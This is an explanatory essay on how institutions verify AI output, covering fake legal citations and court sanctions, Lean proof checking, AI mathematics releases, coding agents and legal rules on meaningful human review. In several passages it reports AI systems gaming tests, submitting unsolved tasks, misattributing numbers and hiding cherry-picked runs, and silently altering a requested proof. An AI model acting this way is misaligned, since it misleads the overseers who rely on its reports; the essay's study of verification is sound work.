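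Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to adopt a special AI rule in February 2026 because existing rules already required accuracy. The article itself favours certificates, arguing that they make lawyers pause before filing. The Fifth Circuit is right that a certificate adds little to the underlying duty. But Starr's wording is still more useful than an ordinary signature because it specifies who must have done what, much as Detroit's settlement specified what police need besides a face match. Florida's wording clearly covers invented cases, but whether it covers *Perconti* depends on whether a court would call a real case cited for an invented principle "accurately cited".

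### Sanctions

Penalties vary widely. In August 2026 the federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) let a lawyer off with a warning after he explained himself and showed he understood how serious the errors were. In *LeTennier*, a mortgage case discussed in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer received a $5,000 sanction over 23 fake citations, many filed after the lawyer knew of the problem. An Ohio judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's' *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). In an Alabama case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer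 in November 2026, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

A lawyer's response after someone found the error often seems to have mattered more to courts than the number of false citations. Castel found bad faith in *Mata* partly because the lawyers kept defending the false cases after their opponents questioned them. In February, the Fifth Circuit imposed a sanction after receiving evasive answers to its questions. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors quickly than to check citations before filing.

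Clients can suffer as well. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* describes an Alabama case in which the court dismissed the entire appeal because of fake citations. One justice wrote that such sanctions should generally fall on the lawyer, but found this lawyer's conduct bad enough to justify dismissal. Judges have also begun to blame opposing lawyers who failed to notice fake citations, according to an ABA Journal report reposted by Currier (2026).

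### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited database of these incidents. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reported a total of 712 cases in December 2025, when Charlotin was finding five or six new ones a day. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so it doesn't include false citations that nobody notices.

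The running total can only rise, but the number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. These figures will probably grow because some decisions are added to the database late. The quarterly numbers imply that 944 cases date from before 2026, more than the December total plus a full month of new cases at six a day.

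The count of reported cases in any period is a product of four quantities:

reported cases = A × f × u × d,

where A is the number of AI-assisted filings, f the share of them in which the AI invents something, u the share of those errors that the filer fails to remove, and d the share of the remaining ones that a court notices and writes about. If AI-assisted filings double and reported cases double, then f × u × d has not changed, and the rise is no evidence that filers have become more careless. It does show that judges have more false filings to deal with. It also sets a minimum for how many there are.

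AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Reported cases fell by 19 percent between the first and third quarters. If AI-assisted filings grew by, say, 20 percent over the same months, reported cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third. That drop could come from better models (lower f), more careful lawyers (lower u), or judges who no longer bother to write about the problem (lower d). Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools.

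He may be right about 2026, but earlier progress was uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. Early models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The best mid-2024 model invented 1.23 percent, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent. The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law. Courts are more likely to miss these than a nonexistent case, so some of the decline may reflect undetected errors.

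Nobody has a good figure for A. According to Brinsa, Stanford researchers examined 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. The full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* includes the words "proving it is another matter".

British numbers need even more care because they include suspected and disputed errors. Lee (2026) knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 entries by October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. People without a lawyer account for 64 percent of the entries. UNC Law Library puts their share in the United States at about 60 percent.

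### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations, refusing to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The parties' lawyers noticed the errors in both cases.

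In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges explained what had happened. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals adopted a written AI policy. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft independently. He also required printed copies of all cited cases to be attached to each draft, so that a judge can check a quotation without having to look up the case.

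The federal courts' Administrative Office issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025. It allowed judges and staff to use AI, advised against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and told users to verify all AI-generated content independently. It left courts to write their own detailed policies. The guidance carries no penalty like those lawyers face, and a judge's signature on an order is not a Rule 11 certification.

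### When several people check and nobody reads the source

Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a brief that passed through several partners at a law firm. The partner who drafted it had eleven years' experience. She used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review her work, which they did. The lead lawyer later told the court that he did not consider reading the cases part of his final review, and that only one of the 58 citations was false. Both lawyers could reasonably describe the brief as reviewed, even though neither had opened the source for the false citation.

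Scientific peer review has the same weakness. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers from three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a check of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, at least 50 of which contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examines 2.5 million papers on four large repositories, estimates that there were at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and finds that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

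Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 to find out how they check citations. The interviewees checked only some citations, because they lacked time or considered checking to be the author's job. One estimated that a reviewer who does not know the field well cannot verify 90 percent of the citations. The average paper at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, cited more than 80 works in 2024, compared with about 15 in the 1980s. At five minutes each, checking 80 references would take a reviewer nearly seven hours. Fang and colleagues also examined the reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only ICLR told reviewers to look up citations, and none of the six explained how to judge whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

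Errors in government reports also get past reviewers. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department accepted the report and published it in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. It also refunded part of the fee.

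Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge doubted this because the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. The Delaware lawyer's correction had a similar fault. Someone who replaces a false source with a real one after writing the sentence may find support for it, but is unlikely to ask whether the sentence should be there. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, reported that KPMG, another large consulting firm, had the same problem in June 2026.

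### How a false citation gains standing

When one of these documents gets through, other people may cite it. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, argues that AI errors become more credible as professionals reuse them. Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, and the firm saves the brief with its past work. A colleague copies the citation, a judge repeats it in an opinion, and a legal database stores the opinion. The next person who looks for the case finds it cited in a judicial opinion, and a careless checker would answer yes to the first question, whether the source exists.

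The Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* followed part of this sequence. A trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and the order relied on two nonexistent cases. By signing it, the judge adopted one side's false argument as the court's own reasoning. The state's Court of Appeals discovered the problem and set the order aside in June 2025.

The fake case *Varghese* is a more hopeful example. Castel attached its text to his 2023 ruling in *Mata*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the text anyway, with links from its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image of it and added warnings. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases.

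The databases could isolate *Varghese* because everyone knew it was fake. Haber is concerned about errors that nobody has identified, and their number is hard to estimate. Many of his opening examples describe what such errors could do, but careless citation had lasting effects well before AI. Fang and colleagues recall a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20 percent of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was real, so a search for invented references would not have flagged it. The best protection against both kinds of error is to open the original source and never to treat another document's citation of it as proof.

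### Do penalties keep lawyers checking?

Cao argues that people check only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, and that courts penalize skipping the check heavily enough that lawyers still check. Peer reviewers face no comparable penalty, and they miss many invented references. The fall in new court cases during 2026 also fits this argument, but improvements in AI models would explain it equally well.

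But the fines alone are too small to have this effect. Suppose a brief has a 2 percent chance of containing an invented authority, half of such errors are caught, and the fine is $5,000. The expected fine is $50, which pays for a few minutes of a lawyer's time. The risk to a lawyer's reputation and licence matters more. If getting caught costs $200,000 in lost work, the expected cost is $2,000, enough to justify several hours of checking. If a better model reduces the chance of an invented authority to 0.1 percent, that expected cost falls to $100. Better software therefore weakens the deterrent, just as it gives Nevada's referees less reason to study an appeal.

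Penalties also do little to deter many of the people who file false citations. Most have no lawyer and no licence to lose, and Liu and colleagues note that these filers often lack access to commercial databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. Judges have written that lighter sanctions failed to deter lawyers. The lawyer in the Delaware case led his firm's work on AI and knew the risks, but he still didn't open *Perconti* despite the prospect of a sanction.

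Courts have another advantage over journals that Cao's argument leaves out, because the parties' lawyers have a reason to look for errors. One side's lawyers spotted them in *Mata*, in the Delaware case and in both of the judges' cases. An author's reviewers gain nothing by finding a false reference. The adversary system works less well when the other side can't afford a lawyer or doesn't read the cases either. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations automatically when a document arrives. This would catch nonexistent cases whether or not the parties can afford lawyers, and leave clerks and lawyers more time to read the real ones.

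## Checking proofs, code and data analyses

Software can confirm in seconds that a cited case exists, but a person still has to read it. In mathematics, software can also check the reasoning. Programmers can run code to see what it does, and an auditor can trace a number in a data analysis to the file it came from. These checks are more reliable than a reader's impression, but each covers less than an institution usually needs to know.

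### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A model that produces nine bad proofs for every good one can still be useful, because the kernel rejects the bad ones.

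Anyone can repeat routine checks on a published Lean proof, such as listing the axioms it uses, running it through a second kernel, and searching it for the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. According to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one release of ten results had no gaps or extra axioms in its main files. None of these checks can confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem.

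Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as natural. No such number exists, since every number equals itself plus 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI that translates the definition with this function can prove in Lean that *n* = 0. The kernel will accept the proof, which is valid for Lean's function even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

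This example simplifies one in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The paper also describes a more basic mistake, in which an AI asked to formalize "there are infinitely many odd numbers" writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean gives no warning. To catch such errors, a person has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and try them on simple cases. Checking whether 0 is a sum of two natural numbers would expose the error in the first example.

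Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one. Reviewers save less time when an AI translates a whole book, because they have to read every definition and theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It relied mostly on other AIs to check that the translations kept the original meaning, and Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but a reader who checked them could not find an accurate one.

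### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

Even when a formal statement matches a paper's claim, a formal proof of it doesn't show that the paper's own proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that result could conclude that the original proof was sound.

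Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a famous result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere. OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that an estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different bound and reaches it by a different argument.

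These differences don't undermine the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes it using its own, weaker estimate. But they matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate, which Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues argue that referees should examine the paper as they would any other, though they do not allege that it is wrong.

They also prove that no program can always determine whether a mathematical definition refers to anything. This is harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve in general. But the result concerns the worst cases, so it gives no estimate of how often AI mistranslates ordinary theorems. A person can't settle every such case either, but an author, unlike the software, knows what she meant.

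### From discovery to recognition

In 1991 Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which is that even if a wave focuses extremely at some moments, it focuses much less at a typical one. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settled two other central conjectures in analysis.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the sequence. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. It then asked outside experts how to organize work on the result and, on their advice, put both versions in a public repository. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked the experts to act as shepherds, who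 would organize groups to understand the results.

The same announcement covered two other discoveries. One disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be. The disproof had a Lean proof, and two of the people who first proposed the hypothesis joined a third specialist to lead verifying and explaining it. The other discovery, in quantum physics, had no Lean proof, and experts including a Nobel laureate were still reviewing it.

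Even after Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians want to understand it because they hope to use its ideas elsewhere. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an OpenAI paper in his field explains routine preparation at length but introduces its main idea deep in the text without comment. "Yes, there's a Lean proof," he writes. "But that doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI had outside mathematicians check its earlier disproof of a geometry conjecture, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it.

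Lean can't check whether a paper credits earlier work, either. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* recognized ideas in the literature that were very similar to those in an AI-generated proof, which had not acknowledged them. She said a human who knew of those ideas and didn't acknowledge them would be committing professional malpractice. Scientific American also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier-Stokes problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it.

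A journal's referees and editors therefore still have to judge whether a paper is new, gives proper credit and explains its argument. Prizes add further stages. Navier-Stokes is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one, as Quanta Magazine notes. The institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Even if a solution had been published immediately, in September 2026, the institute could not have considered an award before September 2028. Local smoothing is not a Clay problem, so that result doesn't need to go through those stages to gain full acceptance.

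### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. The repository included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to some of the papers, has a Lean badge beside each group with a formal proof, so readers can see which ones a machine has checked.

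The badge marks a real difference in standing, but it shouldn't replace reading the formal statement. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They consider it normal for research mathematics that OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

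That leaves about 216 problems whose main results have no Lean proof. If one expert refereed them all and spent a month on each, the work would take 18 years. OpenAI announced another group of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and attributes the arguments to its model. Readers therefore know who is responsible for any errors, but someone still has to check the proofs to find them.

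### Lattice cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods that rely on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). All the proofs had passed the proof checker Lean.

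Cryptographers therefore didn't have to argue over whether the proofs were valid. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Knowing the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone can break a key of a particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps needs about 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 1,024, which is vastly fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ but still far too many for any existing computer.

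The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), an outside panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel also expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers, judgments that Lean could not have checked.

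The panel had no power over the standards, which belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On December 3, the agency announced in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A company deciding whether to keep using ML-KEM could now rely on the agency responsible for it instead of interpreting four research papers itself. If the attack improves as the panel expects, the cryptographers and NIST will have to repeat their assessments, even though the original proofs will remain correct.

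### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Programmers usually check an AI's code by running tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. If the tests pass, a reviewer decides whether to merge the change into the shared code that others build on. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to stop customers from using a voucher twice. The tests enter the same voucher twice in one browser, and the agent passes them by recording used vouchers only in that browser. A customer who switches to a phone can use the voucher again.

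Better tests would have caught this error. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a standard coding benchmark on which many solutions that had counted as correct failed once researchers made the tests more thorough. But a code change can pass thorough tests and still be unfit to merge because it duplicates existing code, creates a security hole, or is too convoluted to maintain. A reviewer has to check for these problems separately.

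An agent's decision to submit its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), four models made 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its attempts but had solved the task in only 44 percent of them, according to a check outside the agent's control.

A test result also applies only to the version tested, so if the agent changes even one line afterwards, the team needs to run the tests again. A reviewer's rejection should stop the code from going live. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which does this, from an advisory review, where the system can record a rejection and run the code anyway. A team can check which it has by rejecting a harmless change and then trying to deploy it.

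### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Data analyses often have no tests. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine AI research agents each wrote 15 papers, one per open problem, and a language model judged whether each paper honestly described the work behind it. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. Commentators tended to call the failures fabrication, like the invented references that reviewers miss.

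Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, compared 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions with the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A paper might report 91 percent accuracy for a new method when that figure came from an earlier run on easier data. Checking only that each number appears in the files is therefore a poor test, and it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers.

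Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the text around a number with the result it supposedly describes. It tests whether the match is better than it would be for similar numbers used as decoys. The checker certified 23 percent of the claims it evaluated. It sends the rest to people without treating them as false. Human annotators judged 78 of 85 certified claims (92 percent) traceable to the right source.

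That is sensible, because most of the uncertified claims were sound. Annotators could trace 57 percent of them in one sample and 72 percent in another. At these rates, in a report with 100 numbers, the checker would certify 23, about two of them wrongly, and leave 77 for people to check, of which 44 to 55 would be traceable. The person's workload would shrink by less than a quarter. A language model given the same evidence recognized more of the sound claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

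Tracing a number to its source doesn't show that the experiment was sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Each reported number could have had a correct source, so someone still had to ask how many runs the agent had tried. But experts do not always question the analytical choices an AI makes.

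### A framework with four human decisions

Eigner and colleagues propose a way to use people's time when AI systems both produce results and run the checks. They distinguish the author's claim from the artefact, which is the formal theorem, script or simulation that a tool actually runs, and from the tool's verdict. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact. The framework adds an audit of whether the artefact matches the claim, and has a person make decisions at four points:

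1. Before the run, the person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and any interpretation that the AI must not choose for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted ambiguous claims and any plain-language translation of an artefact that matches its claim only in part.
3. After the audit, which an AI may carry out, the person decides what to do about each open mismatch. The options are to try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and list what remains unproved.
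4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms unclear entries in a record of what the human and the AI each contributed.

The list of claims is fixed before any tool runs, so the AI can't quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. The AI must also write each tool's version of a claim from the original wording, because translating one tool's code for the next would carry over any misreading.

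In a small trial, one claim was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The AI tested both readings. Lean and Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic calculation, disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both. Only the author could say which reading she had intended.

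The trial covered two simple claims and stopped before the audit, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors the framework catches or how much time it takes. Eigner and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the framework. The same AI writes the versions for all the tools, so it can misread a claim the same way each time. The tools will then agree, and the framework directs less human attention to claims on which they agree. A person should therefore check a random sample of the claims that appear to have no errors.

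### Judging research that no tool can check

Some claims need a physical experiment to check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. A Stanford researcher chose two candidates and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of the researcher's choices helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. The AI's list was a good set of leads, but the researcher couldn't know which drugs worked until the lab tested them.

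Before paying for such tests, someone has to decide which proposals deserve them. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, measured whether AI models could make this kind of judgment about research on AI safety. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident of a clear difference. The best model chose the same proposal as that researcher 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other experts. Guessing would score 50 percent. In a rerun in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it, according to Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*

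Before any discussion or selection for confidence, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that the researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and the 77 percent figure comes from pairs chosen for their large difference in score. The benchmark measures only expert preference, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. One expert's approval of a proposal is therefore weak evidence that it is good, even if the expert read it carefully. An institution would learn more by asking several people to score the proposal separately and then discuss their reasons.

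### When verification becomes a ritual

As AI-written papers multiply, journals and conferences may be tempted to have AI predict the scores that reviewers would give. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that this would produce more scores without more checking. Their model starts from the same kind of limit as Naito's formula for review capacity. If claims arrive at Λ times the rate at which reviewers can verify them, reviewers verify a share *q* = 1/Λ (or all of them, if Λ is at most 1) and judge the rest by cheaper signs, such as polish or benchmark scores. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

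ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*),

where *r* is the variance of the error in those cheaper judgments divided by the variance of true quality. If *r* is 1 and claims arrive at twice the rate reviewers can handle, the correlation is 0.89. At five times that rate, it is 0.78. These figures are probably too high, because the formula treats each score as an average of a verified part and an unverified part. If reviewers verify some papers fully and others not at all, the term (1 − *q*)² becomes (1 − *q*), and the correlations fall to 0.82 and 0.75.

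The model also predicts that authors will put less effort into being right as checks become rarer, because polish then counts for more of the score. You and colleagues therefore want AI to do work that reviewers can inspect, such as running a paper's code and looking for errors. This would help only if the AI's checks were reliable, and they may not be, given the language model that accepted three times as many misattributed numbers.

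Adding more formal checks can also fail. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes audits that give comfort without examining much. You and your colleagues cite an example from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where organizers in 2024 tested an AI assistant that helped authors complete a checklist about their papers. Compliance improved, but authors could also satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. A conference can make this harder by requiring the script and data behind each main result and having someone run the script on the data.

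## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An author can satisfy a conference's checklist with made-up justifications, and an employer or agency can similarly satisfy a review requirement by having someone sign off on a decision without examining it. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to define when a person takes a real part in a decision. Several of these laws regulate a decision only if no human was meaningfully involved, which gives companies a reason to say that one was.

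### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruiting without human intervention. An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

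A company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every output, according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities completed in February 2018. The authorities wrote that organizations cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. Organizations should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but they have since taken a similar approach in two important rulings.

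### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency explained its general method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could point to an employee who had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but said it had decided nothing and so owed the woman no explanation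 under the rules on automated decisions.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority. It didn't specify how often a lender must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. A lender's employees might read each file carefully and still follow good scores nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement alone isn't enough to show whether they made the decisions.

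### Uber's risk team

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company then shut some of them out of its app, which ended their work for Uber. Several drivers sued in Amsterdam. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated the cases and that two employees had to agree before it dismissed a driver. A district court accepted this account in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human part in Uber's dismissals of drivers had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no evidence that they had heard the drivers' side before deciding. Adding a second employee didn't help Uber, because it couldn't show what either of them had done. The ruling leaves open whether the software was right about any of the drivers, since Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against correct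 automated decisions as well as wrong ones.

### Britain's new articles

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its version has had Articles 22A to 22D in place of Article 22 since February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as performance at work.

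The new articles also make automation easier, because organizations no longer need consent, a contract or specific legal authority for most solely automated decisions. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires organizations to tell people about any significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much of the protection in Britain therefore now comes from human review after a decision, rather than human involvement in making it. Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The government could use them to make the test stricter or to accept a weak form of review.

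The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, first issued guidance on AI in 2020, under the old article. It expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, all the available input data and other relevant factors. They must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated. This test is more careful than looking at the rate of agreement alone, because it lets an organization whose software is usually right show that its staff examined the cases.

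### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the act itself uses.

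The organization that uses the system has to choose the overseers, who under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The paper also cites an EU-commissioned study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the act's obligations.

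For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this disproportionate for police, border or asylum authorities can exempt them. The rule might not have protected Robert Williams in Detroit, since the same resemblance could have misled both reviewers.

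The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has specified who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. That is partly unfair, since Article 26(2) describes the overseer and requires the system's user to find one. But neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

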